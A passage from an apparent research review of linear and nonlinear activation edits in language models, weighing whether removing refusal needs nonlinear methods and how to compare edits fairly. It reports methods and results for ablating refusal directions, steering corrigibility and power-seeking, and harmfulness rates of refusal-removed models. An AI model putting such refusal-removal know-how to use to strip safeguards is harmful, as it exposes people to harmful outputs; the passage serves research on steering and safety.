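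Erasing a concept can still greatly reduce accuracy on a task that is strongly correlated with it. Akbari and colleagues varied how strongly race and sentiment were correlated in the tweets, then ran Obliviator without sentiment labels until a classifier predicted race with 55% accuracy. When race and sentiment were unrelated, sentiment accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, it fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. Harm and refusal are also strongly correlated, so erasing refusal could cause a similar loss of information about harm.

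### Edits that stay near natural activations

An eraser may also move activations to places where the model never puts them. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to avoid this by using natural activations, the ones a model computes from ordinary text, as a guide. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Train a neural network to read the concept from the current activations.
2. For each activation, find the direction in which a small step would change the network's prediction fastest.
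3. Find the nearest natural activations and the main directions in which they vary.
4. Keep only the part of the first direction that lies along these others, giving more weight to those with more variation, and scale the result to a unit vector u.

The edit is then

x' = x − λ(u·x)u

With λ = 1, the edit is directional ablation. In this method, both u and λ vary between activations, so the edit as a whole is nonlinear. The method limits λ so that each step covers only a fraction of the distance to the neighbouring activations. To save time, it retrains the network only every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and a projection that removes the largest differences in covariance.

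Avitan and colleagues tested 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, using activations from halfway through each model. They erased three concepts: gender while keeping profession, sycophancy while keeping the preferred answer, and safety while keeping helpfulness, for a total of 39 combinations of model and concept. They limited how much accuracy each method could lose on the information to be kept, then measured leakage, the number of percentage points by which a new probe's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common answer.

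| Method | Average leakage, loss limited to 1 point | Average leakage, loss limited to 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 18.6 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 0.0 |

MANCE++ exceeded the 1-point limit in six of the 39 combinations and the 3-point limit in two, and the averages exclude these cases. With the 3-point limit, a variant that ignored the natural activations leaked 9.8 points and stayed within the limit in only 30 combinations. This suggests that staying near natural activations helps, but the variant also used one step size for every activation, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the choice of direction.

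The need for a nonlinear eraser depended on the concept. Linear erasers already erased sycophancy, so MANCE gave no further improvement. Gender was much harder to erase. With losses of up to 5 points allowed, MANCE++ brought the probe to chance in 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did so in none.

MANCE++ reduced the probe's accuracy to chance in 11 models on safety, the concept closest to refusal. The examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired answers labeled for safety and helpfulness. These labels describe existing answers and don't record whether the model being edited would refuse the request. The result therefore concerns information about the safety of text, which is closer to harmfulness than to the decision to refuse.

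### When a probe fails for the wrong reason

A probe that scores at chance doesn't prove that the information is gone. Akbari and colleagues trained one large network to erase gender in a single step. Their neural-network probes scored no better than chance on the result, but a support vector machine classifier with a Gaussian kernel scored about 80%. When they compressed the activations to fewer dimensions and retrained the neural-network probes, these also reached about 80%, so the original probes had failed to learn to use information that was still there. For their main results, they therefore ran ten probes of these two kinds and reported the highest score.

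Avitan and colleagues used a less demanding test, measuring leakage with one kind of small neural network, much like the one that MANCE trains against. They also chose the round with the lowest leakage on the test data, which makes an average of 0.0 easier to reach. Since the kernel erasers protected only against the kind of probe they were trained on, the MANCE results would be more convincing with a wider range of probes.

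Simai and colleagues tried other kinds of probe on their autoencoder. On Bias in Bios, these predicted gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, close to the 53.7% from guessing. The researchers found more leakage on a dataset of tweets labelled by race and by whether they mention another user. Guessing race there gives 50.1% accuracy. A neural network reached 52.9%, and a probe that copies the label of the nearest examples reached 57.3%.

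They also tested for dependence without training a probe, by computing HSIC between the edited activations and the labels. They then shuffled the labels 500 times and recomputed HSIC each time. If the real value is higher than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, the activations are probably not independent of the concept. They repeated this test on 20 separate samples from each of two tweet datasets. If the activations were independent, about one sample in 20 would fail by chance.

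| Tweets per sample | Samples failing, mention task | Samples failing, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Some dependence on race therefore remained, though it was so faint that detecting it took thousands of examples. The unedited activations failed every time, even with only 1,000 tweets. The guarantee of nonlinear guardedness requires complete independence, so it doesn't strictly apply to these trained autoencoders.

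If the edited activations were independent of gender, a profession classifier would also predict each profession equally often for men and women. Akbari and colleagues checked this for BERT and found that Obliviator reduced the average gap only from 2.0 to 1.5 percentage points, so the edited activations probably still carried some information about gender.

### From probes to generated text

The tests of the kernel method, LEOPARD, Obliviator and MANCE measured what new classifiers could read from the edited activations. None measured refusal in generated text. A new classifier can adapt to the edit, but the later layers of a language model keep the weights they learned from ordinary activations. An eraser could therefore prevent every classifier from detecting a concept and still leave the model refusing everything or writing nonsense. Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator's output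 may not have the right number of dimensions to go back into the model.

Simai and colleagues ran language models on edited activations to study toxicity and gender. For toxicity, they trained the autoencoder on activations from just before the output of Qwen2.5 7B. As the model generated text, they encoded each activation and decoded it with the label "non-toxic". This ruined the text, raising its perplexity under the unedited model from 3.44 to 2,807. The text was just as bad when they didn't change the concept label, so the damage came from small errors in reconstructing the activations. An autoencoder with a larger code, trained on more token positions, brought perplexity down to 10.9 and cut the toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.050.

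An autoencoder can therefore keep a profession readable while losing details that a language model needs to write. Simai and colleagues got better text by adding only the change that the decoder makes when its label changes:

h' = h + β[d(e(h), c') − d(e(h), c)]

Here h is the original activation, e is the encoder, d is the decoder, c is "toxic", c' is "non-toxic" and β sets the strength. Any error that appears in both decoded versions cancels out. The paper compared this edit with three simpler ones, at strengths that kept the text about equally close to the prompt's topic.

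| Edit | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.163 | 3.44 |
| Mean matching | 0.095 | 3.74 |
| Activation addition | 0.076 | 4.03 |
| Mean and covariance matching | 0.078 | 3.94 |
| Autoencoder, β = 1 | 0.074 | 3.81 |

The nonlinear edit had the lowest toxicity by a small margin, while mean matching had slightly lower perplexity. At the strongest settings, the nonlinear edit and covariance matching had the same toxicity score (0.018), but the nonlinear edit had lower perplexity (6.86 versus 7.66). This version of the nonlinear edit adds to the original activation, so the guarantee about the encoded activation doesn't cover the result.

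The gender experiment edited Llama-2-7B's activations at the end of a biography and tested whether the model then preferred words for the other gender as its next token. With activation addition it did so 92.6% of the time, yet new probes could read the original gender from the edited activations with 99.3% accuracy, up from 78.1% before the edit. Accuracy may have risen because the edit moved each gender's activations in a different direction, which would have added information about gender to them. When the autoencoder's output fully replaced the activation, the preference changed 99.2% of the time and the probes' accuracy fell to 63.3%. The autoencoder therefore hid much more of the original gender than activation addition did, but improved control over the next word by a fairly small amount. Profession accuracy also fell, from 56.2% to 49.5%.

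## Nonlinear steering judged by behaviour

In the toxicity experiment by Simai and colleagues, a nonlinear edit did only slightly better than simpler ones. Other researchers have designed nonlinear methods specifically for steering, which means changing activations to make a model behave in a chosen way, and they judge these methods mainly by the model's resulting behaviour. Most of these studies did not test refusal, but one group controlled it by rotating activations, and another used a trained network to reduce over-refusal.

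### Straight steps and curved surfaces

Activations from ordinary text occupy only part of activation space. If that part is curved, moving an activation in a straight line can take it outside, and later layers then receive inputs unlike those they were trained on.

Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1. Adding (−1, 1) moves the point (1, 0) to (0, 1), which is also on the circle. Adding half of that vector to (1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5), inside the circle, and adding the full vector to (0, 1) gives (−1, 2), well outside it.

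*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of text-to-image models, gives a formula for following a curve instead. Let e(x) be the position of activation x along a fitted curve, and let γ(z) be the point at position z. The edit is

x' = x + γ(e(x) + a) − γ(e(x))

On a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, so the edit adds the same vector aw to every activation, which is ordinary activation addition. On a curve, the added vector depends on where the activation starts.

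Curvature doesn't always require a nonlinear edit, though. Adding one fixed vector can't move every point on the circle a quarter of the way round, but multiplying by the matrix for the linear map (x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁) can.

Requiring an edited activation to match a natural one exactly is also too strict. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves, under some assumptions, that adding a steering vector almost surely produces an activation that no prompt could produce. The same is probably true of most points on a fitted curve, since natural activations are separate points and the curve fills the gaps between them. It is more useful to measure how far an edited activation is from natural ones and whether that distance affects behaviour.

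### Curveball steering

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, apply this idea with a polynomial kernel. Kernel PCA finds the main directions of variation among the kernel's features. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the activation's coordinates φ(x) in the kernel-based space.
2. Add a multiple of ẑ, the direction from the average coordinates of one class to those of the other.
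3. Use an approximate inverse, ψ, to turn the new coordinates back into an activation.
4. Add back whatever part of the original activation the kernel coordinates had missed.

The result is

x' = ψ(φ(x) + aẑ) + x − ψ(φ(x))

The step is straight in the kernel-based space but usually curved in activation space.

Raval and colleagues first tested Curveball on artificial data. They placed two classes on separate patches of a sphere and mapped the points into 512 dimensions. The sphere's radius was 10/κ, so a higher κ meant more curvature. They compared Curveball with adding the difference between the class means, and measured how close the edited points came to the target class and how far they landed from the surface.

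Curveball and the linear method performed similarly when κ was below 2. Above a κ of about 8, the linear method broke down by pushing points far off the surface, while Curveball remained stable. When κ was above 10, Curveball strayed about a third as far from the surface as the linear method did. Curveball approached the target at least as well as the linear method in 72.9% of the conditions.

The spheres show that a fixed straight step can fail on a curved surface, but the threshold of 8 doesn't apply directly to a language model. As κ rose from 0.1 to 20, the radius shrank from 100 to 0.5, while the range of steering strengths stayed the same. A strong step could therefore overshoot partly because the sphere was small. Scaling the steps to the radius would have separated the effect of shape from that of size.

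To look for curvature in real activations, Raval and colleagues trained networks to compress activations into short codes and rebuild them. For pairs of codes, they divided the length of the shortest path along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the codes. Many ratios were well above 1, which they interpret as evidence against a linear geometry. However, the ratio, as the paper defines it, can reflect stretching as well as curvature. For example, if rebuilding multiplies each code by 5, the ratio is 5 even on a flat surface.

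### Results on two language models

Raval and colleagues tested four behaviours and four traits in two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. They did not test refusal, so their results do not show how much Curveball would improve refusal removal. For the behaviours, the table gives the rise, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the matching answer to a two-option question. For the traits, it gives the rise in a language-model judge's score out of 100.

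| Behaviour or trait | Llama, linear | Llama, Curveball | Phi, linear | Phi, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
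| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |

Curveball did better than the linear method in ten of the 16 comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. Its largest gain was for corrigibility in Phi, where the linear method had almost no effect. Linear steps may not work there, or the ones tried may have been too small. The two methods measure strength in different spaces, so matching their numerical strengths doesn't make the comparison fair. The results also cover only the size of the intended effect, not off-target damage.

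Raval and colleagues suggest that Curveball works partly because it moves different activations by different amounts. In three of the four behaviours, it tended to move activations further the further they were from their counterparts in the other class (correlations of 0.38 to 0.54). These were also the three behaviours on which it beat the linear method in Llama. The correlation was −0.42 for corrigibility, the fourth behaviour, and close to zero for the four traits.

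But directional ablation and the affine correction also move different activations by different amounts. These tests compared Curveball with only one linear method, a fixed vector, so Curveball's advantage might shrink or disappear against an affine edit.

### From Tuesday to Friday

The clearest case for steering along a curve comes from concepts whose values have a natural order. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. The curve formed a loop with the days in order. The model's output probabilities formed a similar loop, because the model gave most of the probability to the right day and much of the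 rest to neighbouring days.

They then replaced the model's activation with points along two paths from the average for one day to the average for another. One path was straight and the other followed the loop:

- straight: h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁
- curved: h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

h₀ and h₁ are the two averages, u₀ and u₁ are their positions along the loop, s turns a position into an activation, and t goes from 0 to 1. The experiment tested 50 points on each path and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts.

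On the curved path from Tuesday to Friday, the most likely answer changes to Wednesday, then Thursday, then Friday. On the straight path, probability jumps between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated tokens is higher than that of any single answer.

A perfect circle shows why. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday is 0.22 from the centre and 0.81 from the nearest days, Wednesday and Thursday. The midpoint of the curved path is 0.45 from both days.

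Wurgaft and colleagues scored each path by how far its outputs strayed from the curve fitted to the model's normal outputs. They measured the distance between output probabilities p and q as

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they overlap less. Lower scores in the table mean more natural outputs along the path.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
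| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Letters and ages form open curves rather than loops, so the advantage isn't limited to cyclic concepts. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would make the outputs change naturally from one day to another. The resulting paths followed the activation curve more closely than straight lines did (average R² of 0.77 versus 0.42). Because the search started from the outputs, the result is good evidence that the loop reflects how the model uses these activations.

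### A cleaner path is not a more complete removal

The weekday experiment strongly supports the claim that nonlinear steering follows a cleaner path between values of a concept, but it doesn't test whether nonlinear steering can remove something that linear methods can't. When t = 1, both formulas give h₁, so the straight and curved paths end at the same activation and produce the same answer.

Even a cyclic concept, such as the day of the week, may not need a nonlinear edit to remove it. If the seven days lie on a circle, ablating the plane of that circle sends them all to one point. Setting every activation to the same place on the circle is also an affine edit. On a perfect circle, rotating by a seventh of a turn is a linear map that moves each day to the next. Real loops are less regular, so following a fitted curve may still be more accurate.

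Curveball's results on language models don't establish the claim about removal either, because the tests measured increases in a behaviour. Wang and colleagues point out that causing a behaviour by adding a direction doesn't show that a single direction reliably controls it. The refusal experiments support this caution, since adding a direction often caused refusal even when ablating it left many refusals in place.

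The order of the intermediate values matters in steering from Tuesday to Friday because Wednesday and Thursday are meaningful answers, so a sudden jump counts against the straight path. If refusal is a yes-or-no decision, an edit only has to move the activation to a place where the model answers, so a sudden jump from refusing to answering would be a success.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that refusal rates rise and then plateau as steering strength increases. This fits the simpler explanation, because a threshold can produce that pattern without a loop or an ordered series of intermediate values.

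A straight step can still fail when a concept has only two values. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 families of binary concepts by adding a difference in means and measuring the change in the probability of a chosen answer. Steering was stronger where the concept was better aligned with the model's output layer. At some layers, a concept was present but not aligned with the output, and steering had no effect. Two classes can also be arranged so that no affine map can erase the difference between them without destroying everything else, as in the earlier example with values of ±1 and ±2.

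A model can refuse partially, by giving a partial answer or offering a safer alternative. A nonlinear edit might also reduce off-target damage by keeping activations closer to natural ones. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) adds a vector and then corrects the result with a diffusion model trained on natural activations. This gave a better trade-off between expressing a concept and writing fluently than adding the vector alone. Whether refusal would benefit is an open question that Wurgaft and colleagues leave for future work.

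### Rotating activations to control refusal

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, did test refusal. Their method rotates the part of an activation that lies in a fixed plane. One axis of the plane is a refusal direction, and the other captures how the estimated refusal direction varies between layers. Rotating every activation by the same angle is linear, but their method usually rotates each one to the same target angle:

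x' = x − Px + ‖Px‖u

Here Px is the part of x in the plane, ‖Px‖ is its length, and u is a unit vector at the target angle. The map is nonlinear. It sends the in-plane parts (3, 0) and (−3, 0) both to 3u but leaves their midpoint, zero, at zero. An affine map that sent both to 3u would send the midpoint there too. An adaptive version adds another nonlinearity by rotating only activations with a positive component along the refusal direction.

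Vu and Nguyen tested the adaptive version on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 104 harmful prompts, trying target angles all the way round the circle. In every model, refusals were common in one part of the circle and much less common on the opposite side, though the effect was weak in Gemma 2 9B. Steering in random planes had little or no effect in five of the six models. Scores on general benchmarks mostly held up, except in Qwen2.5 3B, where they fell over part of the circle.

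As the target angle moves through a full turn, the models change from refusing to answering and back to refusing. The behaviour has to return because a full turn ends at the angle where it began, so the return is not evidence that refusal is cyclic. The weekday loop, in contrast, appears in the model's unedited activations.

The non-adaptive version often made the two 3-billion-parameter models write incoherent text. The adaptive version kept perplexity lower and closer to normal, so editing only some activations seems to reduce damage. But both versions use the nonlinear rotation to a target angle, so comparing them doesn't show that rotation is better than an affine edit. Vu and Nguyen argue that addition and ablation are restricted forms of rotation once the model normalises the length of its activations.

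Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the effect of an activation's direction from that of its length by comparing two edits. Spherical steering turns an activation until it has a chosen cosine with a concept direction and keeps its length fixed. The other edit adds just enough of the concept direction to reach the same cosine. The two edited activations therefore differ only in length.

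Across seven models, probes could read truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from an activation's direction almost as well as from the whole activation, but hardly at all from its length. Under strong steering, however, allowing a modest increase in length reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 with little change in the intended effect, so strictly preserving length does not always produce better text. The experiments did not cover refusal.

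### Reducing over-refusal with an energy function

The most direct comparison between nonlinear and linear steering on refusal concerns harmless requests. Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*, trained a neural network to give each activation a number, its energy. The network learned to give low energy to activations from appropriate replies and high energy to those from inappropriate ones. Appropriate replies were answers to harmless requests and refusals of harmful ones. As the model writes, the method takes a small step towards lower energy:

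x' = x − η∇E(x)

Here ∇E(x) is the gradient of the energy, and η sets the size of the step. If E were linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere and the edit would be activation addition. If E were quadratic, the edit would be affine. With a deeper network, the step can vary with x in more complicated ways.

The table shows the percentage of requests that each of five models answered on a difficult over-refusal benchmark. Single-vector ablation is an earlier method for reducing over-refusal, and "best other method" is the highest score among three other steering methods.

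| Model | Unedited | Single-vector ablation | Best other method | Energy steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 76.6 | 81.1 | 82.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8 | 65.5 | 75.7 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 95.5 | 95.8 | 96.2 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.0 | 77.6 | 80.3 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 81.1 | 82.6 | 84.1 | 84.8 |

Energy steering scored highest on every model, but its lead over the best other method was only 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points. It had a clearer advantage in avoiding off-target damage. On one set of harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B answered 10.7% before any edit, 14.6% after single-vector ablation and 9.4% with energy steering. Energy steering did not change scores on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, in any of the five models, while the other methods lowered them by up to 2.8 points.

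This is the best evidence so far that a nonlinear edit can be more selective about refusal, but it is weaker evidence that the nonlinearity is responsible. The energy network was trained directly on examples of both kinds of mistake, refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones, and it adjusts the activations at every token. The rival methods differ in their training as well as in the form of their edits, and at least one of them, conditional activation steering, is also nonlinear as a whole.

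The task may seem to require a nonlinear edit because whether a refusal is appropriate depends on the request. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and the second is 1 when the model refuses and −1 when it answers. The appropriate cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the inappropriate ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These are the opposite corners of a square again, so no linear probe can guard against both mistakes. Yet the linear map

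(x₁, x₂) → (x₁, x₁)

corrects both by making refusal follow harmfulness. It would work only if the model represented harmfulness correctly along a direction. If the model wrongly represented a harmless request as harmful, this edit would preserve the mistake.

A quadratic energy function would be a useful control, because it can separate the corners of the square while still giving an affine edit. If it matched the neural network when trained on the same examples, the network's extra nonlinearity would have contributed little. Jiang and colleagues instead show a t-SNE picture in which a curved boundary separates harmful from harmless activations better than a straight one. But t-SNE distorts the activations, so a boundary that is flat in the full space can look curved in the picture.

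### Flow methods and a matched comparison

Flow methods use a network to assign a velocity to every point in activation space, then move an activation in many small steps. In *UniSteer*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) control the flow with a written description of the desired behaviour. They move an activation partway back towards random noise under one description, then forward again under another. They tested the method on personality traits, truthfulness and instructions with several constraints, but not on refusal. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) uses a flow to shorten a model's reasoning, and notes that such flows can push activations towards infinity when training goes wrong.

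Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma 2 models and tasks. The methods included spherical steering, a flow method and one that follows the gradient of a learned nonlinear function. None of the activation methods expressed the target concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects. They measured refusal as one of the side effects, so the comparison doesn't show how well any method removes it.

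Methods that learned their edits through training tended to have better trade-offs than those that computed them directly from activations. The trained methods include linear edits (fixed vectors) as well as nonlinear ones (flows), and spherical steering is nonlinear but untrained. Some of the advantage reported for trained nonlinear methods may therefore come from the training, and a linear edit trained on the same examples could have it too.

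## What would show that nonlinear removal is needed

No experiment can try every affine edit. Researchers can only compare a nonlinear edit with the best affine edit they can find, and make the comparison fair. A convincing comparison would meet six conditions, and none of the experiments described so far meets them all:

1. The scoring separates refusals, coherent answers and broken text.
2. The two edits cause the same off-target damage.
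3. The comparison covers a range of sizes for each edit.
4. The affine edit can use several dimensions, and researchers fit it to the same data for the same goal.
5. The nonlinear edit is too limited to produce the new behaviour by itself.
6. The advantage holds on kinds of refusal that neither edit met in training.

### Scoring refusals and broken text

Refusal can appear to have been removed when the model's replies are just incoherent. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested whether a refusal direction found in one kind of model also works in another. In one test, they took a direction from the recurrent model Falcon-Mamba and removed the matching direction from Mistral 7B, a transformer. The classifier Llama Guard 3 rated 92.5% of the replies to harmful prompts as harmful, but only 3.0% of the replies passed a coherence check, so they did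 not use the result as evidence.

The same error can make an edit seem to produce harmful replies when it has only made the text incoherent. With an existing steering method meant to make Falcon-Mamba refuse more, all of the model's replies were scored as harmful, but only about 9.5% were coherent.

Phrase matching also counts gibberish as a non-refusal, and it counts a reply as a refusal even if the model says it refuses and then does the task. In another test by Bosco and Srinivasan, 169 of 200 replies opened with a disclaimer, but Llama Guard 3 rated 60 of the 200 (30%) as harmful. Only 31 replies didn't open with a disclaimer, so at least 29 of the replies rated harmful must have.

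To check the classifier Llama Guard 3, two people independently labelled 300 replies without knowing which model or edit had produced them. They agreed on whether the model had helped with the harmful request for 89.0% of the replies. On 97 replies where they agreed and the classifier's verdict was available, the classifier matched their label 94.8% of the time. All five errors were safe replies that it rated harmful.

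A classifier can be accurate overall and still distort a comparison if it makes more errors on one edit than on another. After Bosco and Srinivasan removed the refusal direction from the recurrent model RWKV-6, Llama Guard 3 rated 54.7% of replies harmful, compared with 32.3% after they removed a random direction. Human raters judged 60.7% and 5.9% harmful. The gap between the two edits was about 22 points according to the classifier and 55 according to the human raters, although the human figures came from only 28 and 17 replies.

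People were less reliable on coherence. The two raters agreed 85.2% of the time, but almost all the replies were coherent, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For coherence, κ was only 0.24, which implies a chance agreement of about 80%. Automatic checks have problems too. Bosco and Srinivasan used one based on repeated words and another mainly on repeated word pairs, and the two checks agreed on 88.1% of 750 replies.

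A comparison of edits should therefore report separate shares for refusals, coherent answers that do the task, and everything else, and people should label a sample of replies from each edit. The replies should also be long enough for problems to appear. One of Bosco and Srinivasan's edits kept Falcon-Mamba's short replies coherent, but when they let the model write replies four times as long, only 10.5% were coherent.

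### Matching the off-target damage

An edit can usually stop more refusals if it is allowed to do more damage, so a lower refusal rate means little unless the damage is the same. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three things that an edit should preserve:

- general abilities, such as fluency and mathematics
- behaviour closely related to the target
- that related behaviour on unfamiliar or adversarial prompts

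Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, only two had tested related behaviour, and none had tested it under such a shift.

Goyal and Daumé tested five linear methods for reducing over-refusal and measured how they affected replies to harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, 97% of replies to plainly worded harmful requests were safe before steering, and the methods changed this by between +1 and −10 percentage points. When the researchers disguised the requests, 55% of replies were safe before steering, and the methods lowered this by 19 to 30 points, so the usual tests, which use plainly worded requests, would have missed most of the damage.

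If an edit is meant to stop every refusal, the related behaviour has to be something other than refusal. One candidate is judging whether a request is harmful, which researchers can test by asking the model directly. They should also test whether the model still disagrees with false premises, since TruthfulQA scores fell after refusal removal.

Damage can also appear on tasks unrelated to refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with publicly available versions that others had edited to remove refusal. The models received a fixed set of reports about 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the following week. The four models made 21,600 predictions covering 18 weeks. The unedited models never refused, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

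| Change after refusal removal | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the price would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |

Both edited models were more optimistic and used fewer words that express uncertainty, but their stated confidence moved in opposite directions. The change in Gemma was tiny, though its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Researchers therefore can't assume that the side effects of removing refusal in one model are the same in another. Averaging positive and negative changes can also hide them, because they can cancel out.

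An ordinary benchmark would probably have missed these effects. Qwen followed the required format as well after the edit as before, and Gemma did only slightly worse. Neither edited model predicted share prices any better, so the optimism was a change in inclination rather than skill.

Fafuła registered the prediction about optimism in advance, while the findings on confidence and wording were exploratory. The study covered one task in Polish, and both edited models came from the same publisher. It also included no model with a random edit of similar size, so the shifts may not be specific to removing refusal.

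Faults in the software around a model can also look like side effects of an edit. The edited Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled part of the prompt, so Fafuła discarded the first results and reran the model with the correct template. To compare two edits, researchers should apply both to the same copy of a model, with the same template and numerical precision.

### Comparing edits of similar size

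Two edits along the same direction can differ greatly in strength. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe a way to put them on one scale. They pair each prompt with a partner from the opposite class. In their main experiments, one prompt makes a true statement and the other a false one, with the same wording otherwise. Let m be the midpoint between the two prompts' components along a direction, and let Δ be the partner's component minus the prompt's own. Setting the prompt's component to v then gives a dose of

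λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the prompt unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the classes, and −1 gives the prompt its partner's value.

In the toy model from the first section, the component along the refusal direction averages 7.8 for harmful prompts and 2.8 for harmless ones. For a pair with these values, m is 5.3, and Δ is −5 for the harmful prompt and +5 for the harmless one.

| New value of the component | Dose, harmful prompt | Dose, harmless prompt |
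|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, 5.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless average, 2.8 | −1 | 1 |
| Zero | −2.12 | 2.12 |

These edits differ in size and effect, though people might describe any of them as "removing the refusal component". The dose also varies between prompts. If a pair has components of 6 and 5, setting the component to zero gives the first prompt a dose of −11. Ahmad and colleagues found that setting a component to its mean gives an average dose near zero, but for one pair the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1.

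An uncontrolled dose can create the appearance of self-repair, in which other parts of a model seem to take over when researchers remove one part. Suppose a model's final score depends on one main direction, which contributes 4λ, and a later one that opposes it and contributes −λ. The score is then

4λ − λ = 3λ

Normally λ is 1 and the score is 3. Setting λ to 0 removes a contribution of 4, but the score falls by only 3 because the later direction stops subtracting 1. This can look like a repair, but the later direction still follows the same rule. When λ is −1, it adds 1, so lowering λ past 0 makes the apparent repair look stronger.

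Ahmad and colleagues call such a direction a counterweight. They looked for counterweights in four models that judged whether statements were true, and measured how much each later direction contributed to the verdict at different doses. For doses between −1 and 1, they fitted a straight line:

contribution = constant + γλ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions that the main ones could influence. It was negative, as it is for a counterweight, for 52 of those 68. The fitted lines also predicted results at doses left out of the fit.

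Self-repair may not mean that removing refusal requires a nonlinear edit. If refusals survive an ablation because of counterweights with constant slopes, a different dose might stop them, and an affine edit can set that dose. However, Ahmad and colleagues didn't test refusal. The four models gave true-or-false verdicts, read from a single token, and GPT-2 Small, an older model, did a task about the names in a sentence. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten attention heads that the edit could reach also followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that counterweights explain why refusal returns after ablation. A component that normally has almost no link to the refusal direction but becomes active after the ablation would be evidence against this. It would be a real backup, though an affine edit at a later layer might still remove it.

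Testing each edit at only one strength can hide a difference between them. Bosco and Srinivasan found this in Zamba2, a model that combines attention with a running state. When they strongly suppressed the refusal direction, 100% of replies counted as harmful, compared with 85% after an equally strong edit along a random direction. Many of these replies were incoherent, because the strong edits broke the model whichever direction they used. With a weaker edit, all the replies were coherent, and the rates were 60% for the refusal direction and 5% for the random one.

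Testing each edit at many strengths and plotting refusals against damage is better than matching the average distance that each edit moves the activations. Matching distance would help, but some of the movement may not affect refusal, so two edits that move the activations equally far can still act on refusal with different strengths.

### Giving the affine edit a fair chance

A nonlinear edit can beat one difference in means because the direction was a bad estimate, because refusal depends on several directions, or because zero was the wrong reference point. An affine edit can fix all three problems. A general affine edit in up to k dimensions has the form

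x' = x + UVᵀx + b

where U and V are matrices with k columns and b is a fixed vector. The columns of V determine which components the edit reads, and the columns of U determine how it moves the activation in response. Directional ablation is the case with V = r, U = −r and b = 0. Activation addition sets U to zero and b to ar. LEACE and flipping also fit this form, so training U, V and b directly covers all the linear and affine edits compared so far.

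The affine edit should have the same training examples, goal and number of attempts as the nonlinear one. Otherwise, the nonlinear edit may do better only because it was trained better, as may have happened with energy steering. The mixed direction of Joad and colleagues shows how much the choice of training prompts can matter even for a one-dimensional edit. Researchers should also increase the number of dimensions, k, until adding more stops helping.

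To isolate the effect of nonlinearity, researchers could train a combined edit:

x' = x + UVᵀx + b + g(x)

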